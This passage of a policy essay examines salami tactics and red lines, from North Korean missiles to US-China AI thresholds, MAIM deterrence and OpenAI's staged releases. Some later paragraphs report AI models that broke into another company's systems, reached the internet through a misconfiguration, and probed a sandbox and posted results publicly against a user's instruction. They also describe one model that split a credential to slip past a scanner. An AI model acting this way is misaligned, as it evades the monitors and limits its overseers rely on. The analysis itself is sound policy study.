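Other evidence also suggests that North Korea's launches may serve purposes other than testing foreign tolerance. The Heritage Foundation argued in 2021 that Pyongyang plans launches long before the American actions that supposedly provoke them. Lee Choon-geun, a South Korean missile expert, thinks the frequent tests of 2026 may be preparation for mass production or for exports to Russia, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea fires unidentified projectile towards sea off its east coast* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War (2026) noted that North Korea did not publicise two launches in August, at least one of which may have involved a new missile. That silence would be odd if the launches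 were meant to test another government's tolerance, although foreign radars would have detected them anyway.

Engineering alone does not explain the gaps, however. A programme that followed only technical needs would hardly have stopped all missile launches for 17 months just after producing an ICBM that still needed testing, then resumed with only short-range missiles. 38 North, which follows the technology closely, thinks political motives for launches probably outweigh technical ones, but it also offers technical reasons for the lack of ICBM flights in 2025, such as a plan to replace the Hwasong-19 with a version that has a more powerful first stage.

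The simplest account that fits both sets of facts is that North Korea's weapons plan determines what it needs to test, and the reaction it expects determines which of those tests it carries out and when. Tolerance meant that short-range launches had few consequences, but it did not cause them. If it had, the number of launches would have grown steadily, but North Korea fired only six ballistic missiles in 2020 and six in 2021, when Washington was no stricter than in 2019.

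North Korea's next ICBM could help to show whether political or technical reasons matter more in limiting its tests. It paraded the Hwasong-20 in October 2025 and has been testing large solid-fuel motors since September 2025. Outsiders don't know whether the missile is ready. If it is, and Kim is holding it back while Trump seeks a meeting, the restraint is political.

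## Whether gradual AI progress makes thresholds easy to slice

Missile range is measured in kilometres and uranium enrichment in percentages, so a government that sets a limit on either can say when someone has exceeded it. AI capability has no agreed unit. In late 2026 the United States and China were discussing the risks of advanced AI, but no published account of their talks describes a limit on developing it or a penalty for exceeding one.

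### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, little more cooperation followed until Xi and Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries had held their first session by the time Xi visited Washington in September.

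During that visit they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

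Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when they would apply. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same week, Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

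The most definite result concerns the military. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. In the first, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A commander who approved a campaign and then let software choose every target would comply with the second version but not the first.

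The agreement has not been put in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi's wish more generally, as keeping AI "under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. The agreement has two of the four components of a red line in the Stanford thesis, a demand and a loose description of a breach, but it has no threat. It also covers how armies use AI and does not limit what developers build.

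### Intelligence recursion as a line

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which would have both a limit and a penalty. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would hold back. The sabotage would escalate in stages, from covert interference to open attack and then to targets unrelated to AI.

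Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would act before its rival succeeded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Either superpower could be the challenger, and each would also be defending against the other.

The clearest line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, rather than research in which AI assists people. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems designing their successors. Such a recursion worries them more than any particular skill because it could turn a short lead into a decisive one.

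The arithmetic supports Hendrycks and Khoja if progress speeds up. If one country is six months behind another and capability doubles every four months, the leader is 2.8 times as capable. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would make it 64 times as capable. They add that people might lose control of what such a process produced, so even the leader's allies would have reason to fear it.

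### Nothing like a missile launch

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the threshold. A challenger must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, the defender must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. MIRI thinks recursion is a poor threshold by all three conditions.

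MIRI's slicing objection is that AI already speeds up AI research and that the speed-up will grow smoothly with each new model, so a developer can move towards recursion without ever taking a step that clearly counts as starting it. MIRI compares this with the trouble defenders have had over Ukraine and Taiwan. It also objects that the line comes very late, and that there may be too little time to react between acceptable uses, such as letting AI write software, and a decisive strategic advantage.

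Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make recursion possible, has a different problem. Developers mostly improve their models broadly, so a model built to program well will probably also be better at AI research, and a rule against models that are good at AI research would cover it too. Developers also can't predict exactly how good their next model will be, and can make it considerably better after training by changing the software around it.

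Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask where China should draw the line if the United States approaches superintelligence gradually. Everyone understands that a nuclear launch calls for a response, but the two see nothing equally unmistakable in AI development. They credit some of their points to *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND Corporation paper by Iskander Rehman and two other strategists. According to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might attack too early. A vague line can thus lead a defender to act too soon, while salami tactics exploit a defender's failure to act in time.

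### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is specific enough, since a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation with full autonomy would clearly justify disruption. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people through deliberately loose words such as "reasonable".

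The legal comparison is weak because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable and both parties have to accept its ruling. No court has that power over Washington and Beijing. The power grid example is better, but it concerns a blackout, a sudden event that everyone would notice. Ambiguity about how large an attack must be to trigger a response may well keep a challenger from trying one. It offers less protection against a challenger that starts well below any plausible limit and adds a little each month, since the challenger learns something about where the limit is from each month without a response.

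Under the 2018 American nuclear posture review, a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Wildeford and Delaney cite this same threat as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If the threat's ambiguity deters attacks on the power grid, it should also deter attacks on data centres. So Hendrycks and Khoja's best evidence that vague threats work also makes the threat behind MAIM harder to believe.

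They do accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as an example of a threshold too vague to shape expectations. They answer that governments could begin with a loose line and sharpen it through regular talks, and that if talks failed, a first small act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. The Super Intelligence Dialogue could in principle be used to sharpen a line, but nothing published from its first months suggests that this has begun.

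### Does capability rise smoothly?

The slicing objection assumes that AI improves in small steps, but whether it does depends on how progress is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, 142.3 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the rise became about 90 percent faster after April 2024. The index has since kept rising by roughly 15 points a year. A government watching it would see a gradual rise that sped up once, with no obvious place to set a threshold.

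Scores on a single test can rise abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can always solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in early September. A government that checked once in spring and once in autumn would have seen the top score go from near zero to over 60 percent.

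Both records can be accurate, because abilities that arrive abruptly but at different times add up to a fairly even rise in an average. A defender should care more about particular abilities than about the average, since a sudden gain in cyberattack ability is more dangerous to it than a general improvement spread over many subjects. A threshold for one dangerous ability is therefore probably harder to slice than a threshold for overall capability.

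People could still argue about whether a model had crossed such a line. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra a second time on the same day, with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory, and the score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. If two governments had agreed on a limit of 90 percent, the model would have been above or below it depending on the software. MIRI had described this difficulty more than a year earlier.

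### Does automated research have a natural line?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but an error of a few points would hardly change the trend.

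The line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose lies at the far end of this scale, where AI leads all the work and people no longer supervise, so a rise from 1 to 26 percent does not look like a crossing. Whether a line has been crossed also depends on which activity it measures. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. Anthropic would therefore have already crossed a line at "AI writes most of the code", but not one at "AI leads most of the research".

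There is still an argument for a natural threshold near full automation of research. Suppose AI does a share s of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

| Share of research that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.4 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times |
| 80 percent | 5 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times |

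Automating the first quarter of the work speeds research up only a little, because people still have to do the rest. Going from 90 to 99 percent removes nearly all of the remaining delay. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, recursion would therefore have different effects from today's AI assistance. This calculation overstates the speedup, since AI systems take time to work and experiments need scarce computing power however few people are involved. Anthropic's figure also covers work that people still supervise, so the work that Claude leads has probably sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of less than 1.4.

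Even so, research speed rises most steeply just short of the proposed line of full automation. A laboratory that kept a few people to approve each plan could automate 95 percent of its research, run up to 20 times as fast, and still maintain that its research was not "fully autonomous". A patrol can likewise stop a few metres short of a border. A defender worried about speed would do better to set the limit well below full automation, but it would again have no obvious number to choose.

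### What a rival can see

Hendrycks and Khoja are optimistic about detection because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, security at most laboratories was lax when they wrote in 2025, and spying on such projects is already part of an intelligence service's job. MIRI is more doubtful, as are Wildeford and Delaney. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether the machines inside are serving customers or designing their successors. Developers might also spread the work among many sites or hide it.

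International inspectors weighed Iran's uranium and could report that the country was 2.2 kilograms over the limit, but outsiders know Anthropic's 26 percent only because the company published it. A company that expected sabotage when the figure reached 50 percent would have good reason to stop publishing it or to change how it counted.

Inspections could close much of this gap. Hendrycks and Khoja want them, and think the threat of sabotage would push states into accepting them. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to act when a rival crosses the line unless it already has the inspections that would let it see the crossing. A state could instead threaten targets that it can see, such as ones unrelated to dangerous AI work, but MIRI expects governments to resist that as blackmail.

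The loop is probably less tight than MIRI suggests, since espionage gives a state some information and a threat need not be certain to have an effect. But a state with incomplete information, like the defender in Wolitzky's model of noisy signals, would have to refuse some ambiguous steps, which here means sabotaging some innocent projects.

### Between a protest and an attack

Escalating sabotage in steps should, in theory, allow more gradual responses. A state could begin with something small and covert and go further only if the rival carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this would hurt even a rival determined to race, because it would have to spend money on protection, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

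The lower rungs of the ladder may achieve little. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and that both sides kept advancing, only more slowly. Schram calls this hassling. Slowing a rival has some value, since a rival whose doubling time rose from four months to six would make a fourfold gain in a year instead of an eightfold one. But sabotage works less well as a penalty. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state would lose about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop. MIRI concludes that a threat strong enough to deter would have to reach beyond AI, which brings back the large and dangerous response that the ladder was supposed to avoid.

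Public opinion makes the upper rungs even harder to justify. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger. It could, but so far people's sense of what is normal has shifted with each new model, and a defender that waits for alarm to build may find that the public has got used to the latest one.

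Governments do have smaller, more manageable responses. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Washington can tighten such rules one type of chip at a time. China can restrict rare earths and other minerals, and the September fact sheet recorded American concern about shortages.

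But export controls are poorly suited to responding to small steps in capability. They limit the models a rival can train later but don't affect the ones it already has. Washington imposes them whatever Chinese laboratories do, so Beijing cannot learn from them which step would bring a penalty or how to get them lifted. They may also become less effective with use. Bessent said that China was buying few of the second-tier chips it could still obtain because it was trying to build its own supply, although he thought China was many years behind.

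### A year's delay at a four-month doubling

Slicing also depends on how fast each side can move. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's June report gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

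The table gives the factor by which task length grows while a government prepares its response.

| Time to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |

If the length of the tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, a developer that improves its model every month increases that length by about 19 percent each time. The developer can fairly say that this month's model is much like last month's. A government that needs a year to gather evidence, consult allies and agree on a response faces an eightfold increase in that time. If it began to act when models could do a day's work unaided, its measures would take effect when models could do more than a week's.

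A year is a reasonable allowance. Trump and Xi took about four months, or one doubling, to go from agreeing on a dialogue to holding its first session, and after six months they had agreed to have guardrails without saying what those were. A prepared act of sabotage would be much quicker, but the government would still have to detect the step, decide that it mattered and accept the risk of retaliation.

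The delay also means that a line has to be set well below the level it is meant to prevent. A government that needs a year to act and wants to stop models from reaching a month's work, or about 160 hours, has to start when they reach 20 hours. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a line at 20 hours would have been too high for it to monitor. A government that set its trigger at 16 hours instead could only expect to stop models at about 128 hours. It would already have had to begin by May, because METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

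These figures describe the length of mostly software tasks in a test suite, and nobody knows how an eightfold gain there translates into military strength. Epoch's index rises by about 15 points over the same year. The mismatch in speed is more certain than the size of the gap, because it depends only on developers releasing models faster than governments reach agreements.

### If the odds of winning jump

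Fearon's model is about land, so applying it to AI is a rough inference. In the model, the defender keeps conceding only as long as its odds of winning a war change smoothly. For AI, the gap between the two countries' capabilities would take the place of land. Both countries can advance in small steps, so if they move at the same pace, neither loses anything to the other.

In the earlier example, the odds are even, war costs 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose a rival's progress takes nothing from the defender today but lowers its odds in a later war. Fighting now is worth 4.5. Waiting is worth 0.5 for this round, plus 0.9 times the value of fighting at the lower odds. The defender waits if the step lowers its chance of winning by less than about 0.6 percentage points, and otherwise fights. If war were four times as costly, the defender would tolerate a drop of about 2.2 points. At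 ten times the cost, fighting at even odds would be worth nothing, and the defender would accept a step of any size.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument therefore depends on a sudden jump in AI progress. They claim that recursion could quickly carry one state to total dominance, and that prospect would also make a threat to stop it believable. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a jump will happen. When they wrote, China was about six months behind, progress was coming at what they call a digestible pace, and a country that fell behind might steal its rival's models. If they are right, no single step would justify an attack, and the leader could gain a large advantage in small steps, provided that its lead grew.

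Even a sudden jump in AI capability might not be enough to make one nuclear power go to war with another, because war between them would be so dangerous. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is partly an attempt to solve this problem with a less dangerous response, sabotaging the rival's AI project. How much less dangerous depends on whether the sabotaged state would retaliate, so the American threat of 2018 is relevant here too.

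Fearon's defender can respond after every step. A defender that can respond only once a year faces twelve monthly steps as one large step, which may be more than it is willing to accept. Rapid progress could therefore make war more likely even if every release is modest. Powell similarly finds that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken attacks, though they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

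## Staged AI releases and what rivals come to accept

Foreign governments learn of most AI advances when a company releases a new model, so the companies largely decide how big each step looks from outside. OpenAI keeps its steps small on principle, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

### Releasing in steps

OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single jump. It therefore treated early models as more dangerous than they looked, and at first withheld GPT-2. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from how people use and misuse the current one.

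An earlier OpenAI statement added a political argument, that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". In later recommendations, the company predicted that daily life will feel "surprisingly constant" while capabilities rise quickly. But if life feels much the same, people may get used to each new model instead of using the time to prepare, and then few of them will ask for regulation.

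Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also criticised the 2025 post, arguing that it tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Similarly, a defender facing salami tactics has to show that the particular step is worth a fight.

### What steady releases do to a rival

Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM, the proposed regime of mutual sabotage, needs governments to regard a large data centre, or the training of a model at the limit of current ability, as something like an act of war. Each uneventful release makes it harder for them to take that view. By the time a rival government worries about the next model, businesses and schools are using the current one, and the same company is selling both. A missile or cyberattack to stop the next model would therefore look like an attack on an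 ordinary industry.

Releases also give rivals information. Foreign engineers can test a public AI system, and OpenAI publishes safety reports on its major releases. A rival that can examine a system has less need to act on a guess, as the defender in Wolitzky's model must. If OpenAI trained the same systems in secret and revealed one every three years, its rivals would have much more reason to panic.

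Staged releases probably make a surprise attack less likely and make it easier for rivals to accept a slow loss of position. Nobody has tested how governments' attitudes change as models improve, but OpenAI's treatment of its own declared thresholds shows how quickly a remarkable level of capability can come to seem ordinary.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. This is how they work for cybersecurity:

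| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model, and have safeguards in place before outside release or large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard |

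Words such as "many" and "reasonably" are open to interpretation, and OpenAI interprets them itself. A group of its leaders advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and top management decides. A board committee oversees them.

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls.

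OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical level. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws to take full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, a restriction that Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

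OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. It did a good deal of work on those safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The order in which OpenAI acted is harder to defend. The framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, and the September announcement applied the 2025 definition. OpenAI therefore both tightened its requirements and judged that Astra met them within 25 days of first suspecting that the model was Critical. A foreign official who had read "halt further development"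 in 2025 would have expected more than a partial pause and a release four weeks later.

That official would also notice that the safeguards stop customers from using Astra to break into computers, and are meant to stop Astra from doing so by itself. They do nothing to reassure Beijing about an American company, or the American government, having a system that can do it.

### After the first crossing

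On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both are at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Sol, the general assistant for everyday work, costs the same as before and is available to ChatGPT subscribers. Eleven weeks after a model first reached the Critical level, the everyday product was at that level too.

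Under OpenAI's framework, a new model needs fresh safeguards only if it may reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not cover, and OpenAI expected that most releases would need few new ones. Reusing protections that have already held up in testing is sensible engineering, but it means that the first crossing delays release by weeks and later ones are likely to cause much less delay. The framework also has no level above Critical, so there is no further cyber threshold to cross, however much better OpenAI's models become at breaking into computers.

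GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. At this level, the framework requires strong security but no special safeguards before release.

The Critical level for self-improvement is close to the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja proposed as a line between states. The framework describes it as fully automated AI research and gives two signs of it: an AI researcher better than any human, and a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. By the simple arithmetic used earlier for automated research, automating 80 percent of the work is enough for a fivefold speed-up, so the second sign could appear well before full automation.

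It would still appear late. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, a company would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. OpenAI did not cite this clause in its September announcement.

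Anthropic, its main American competitor, loosened its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in February 2026. Under the new version of its safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

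There is a reasonable case for such conditions, because a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. A foreign rival might even welcome a company's promise to pause when far ahead, because that is when the rival has most to fear. But Anthropic's main competitor is usually another American company, at most a few months behind. The United States could be far ahead of China without either American company ever being far enough ahead of the other to pause.

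### Pauses and a cancelled release

Companies still interrupt frontier training, so it has not become completely normal. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" and estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

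On 20 September a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said in mid-November that training had resumed "only recently", so some of the work may have stopped for longer.

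OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Bloomberg quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Holding back a finished model is expensive when OpenAI is competing with Anthropic for business customers, so the decision was probably not just for show.

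But the two announced pauses add up to only 25 days. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, 25 days without any progress would leave it about 13 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been. OpenAI also continued some training during the first pause. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1.

Most of the interruptions also followed bad behaviour by a model. Only the partial pause of 7 August was a response to capability alone, and OpenAI worked on the controls until the model could go ahead. People inside and outside the company are clearly still alarmed when a model breaks out of its test environment. It is less clear that they are alarmed when a model is just more capable than the last one, which is what a rival state would want to limit.

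Governments have not become entirely used to the technology either. Washington and Beijing agreed on their AI dialogue and incident channel the same month OpenAI released its first Critical model. But an incident channel deals with accidents, and both countries kept training larger models.

### What rivals do not see

Companies use their models before they sell them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that a limited number of staff used for long tasks before any public release. Outsiders knew of the model from about May 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had disproved a conjecture in geometry. They did not learn until 20 July that the model had also spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the software meant to contain it. It had found one and posted its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them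 only on an internal channel.

By then OpenAI had paused internal access, built new safeguards and, several weeks earlier, restored limited access. The company counts this as iterative deployment too, and it did find failures before many people were exposed to them. But society cannot adapt to a model it has not seen. A foreign government that judges American progress by public releases sees fairly smooth steps and does not know how far ahead the internal models are. Yet the internal models do the research that would produce an intelligence recursion.

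The gap between what a company has built and what it has released may often be small, because a company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it. The gap could grow if companies held models back for safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, or kept the best ones for their own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, but rivals can observe only the public release.

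OpenAI has also faced the defender's problem in its own monitoring. In one test, a scanner blocked the long-horizon model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them later, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. OpenAI concluded that each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved, and it built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause it. A company can do this because it has a record of every action and controls the machine.

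### A tactic or commercial drift

There is little sign that OpenAI sizes its releases to avoid a reaction from Beijing, as a challenger using salami tactics would. It has customers and competitors to think about, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Wildeford and Delaney describe a deliberate strategy America might use to win the race, which would include making it hard for rivals to judge the state of American AI. OpenAI instead announced in August that its unreleased model might have reached the most dangerous level on its scale. A challenger trying to keep its rivals calm would probably not have disclosed that.

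Some of the effect is intentional, however. OpenAI says it releases models in steps so that the public and its institutions can adjust to them. Its reasons are respectable, but foreign governments adjust as well. Washington can then use what its companies have gained, even if it did not plan those gains, as John Quincy Adams did with the forts that Andrew Jackson had captured in Florida.

Staged AI releases look more like drift than a tactic so far, and that affects how a rival should respond. A challenger that is testing a defender learns from whether the defender protests. OpenAI's release dates seem to depend on its products, its competitors and its safety tests, so a protest from Beijing would probably change nothing unless Washington acted on it.

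However, the companies have stopped several times for their own reasons, and a model that escapes its sandbox is a danger to China too. A rival could therefore expect to gain more by sharing evidence of such failures than by threatening the data centres. An attack might also persuade Washington to take over the companies' work and hide it, turning unplanned drift into deliberate policy.

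## Drawing and enforcing thresholds that resist slicing

Beijing cannot say that an American AI release crossed an agreed limit, because the two governments have never set one. A government that does set a limit has several ways to make slicing harder. A patient challenger can get around most of them, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Natural breaks and countable limits

Some limits mark a natural break between one kind of act and another. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so a state that set off even a small bomb in the atmosphere had plainly broken it. The treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped those at 150 kilotons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,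 use the 1974 cap as a precedent for limits on AI and point out that numerical limits prevent disputes over what words mean. But a test of 151 kilotons differs so little from a legal one of 149 that the violation hardly seems worth protesting.

Western leaders faced the same choice over Iran. Jacques Hymans and Matthew Gratias compare President Obama's red line, an Iranian nuclear weapon, with Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's, the capability to make one. Netanyahu's line in effect treated a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, as equal to the bomb itself. His line came earlier, and inspectors could check it by weighing uranium, but Iran could have stopped a kilogram short. Obama's line marked a clearer break but did not rule out any step short of a weapon.

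Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises governments' preference for what they can measure. He argues that American debates during the Cold War focused on the nuclear balance and treaty loopholes and neglected Soviet goals, which determined whether the loopholes mattered. He sees the same mistake in policy on Iran. The size of a stockpile doesn't explain why a government wants it. But a defender usually can't see an adversary's goals, as British ministers found with Hitler, and a breach of a measurable limit is at least some evidence of those goals.

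### Tripwires

A tripwire makes even the smallest step available to a challenger a large one. A challenger can take an empty island without hurting anyone. If a powerful state has twenty soldiers there, the challenger has to capture or kill them to take it, and that state would find it hard to do nothing.

This is one way to follow the main advice in *Salami Tactics*, which is to leave the decision to escalate with the challenger. Threats made after a seizure shift that decision to the defender. At his confirmation hearing as secretary of state in January 2017, Rex Tillerson said that the United States should tell China to stop building islands and that it would lose access to those it had. Enforcing this would have required the US Navy to start the confrontation.

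Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis and cites West Berlin, where the Western garrison was far too small to win a battle. He calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea". By his count, no third party in the past century has fired a shot to defend the victim of an island grab, so a promise of help may not convince a challenger unless troops are already there.

Altman also warns that sending troops can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli itself. Japan has no troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. He sees this as a serious vulnerability, but stationing troops there would be risky, and Japan's opportunity to do it shrinks as China grows stronger. South Ossetia closed its crossing points in response to Georgia's police post near Chorchana, even though the post had no soldiers. Choosing whose troops to send is also difficult, since an ally's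 troops may not deter an adversary and American troops may not be worth the risk.

A challenger can also bypass a tripwire force, as East Germany did when it closed the border in Berlin without touching a Western soldier. Maass therefore prefers forces that can also slow an attacker. He thinks deployments such as the battalions NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states work best when they strengthen local defences. The time gained may matter a lot, because Colas, citing Altman's research, reports that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail. But challengers tend to pick places their rivals don't value enough to garrison.

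### Responses prepared in advance

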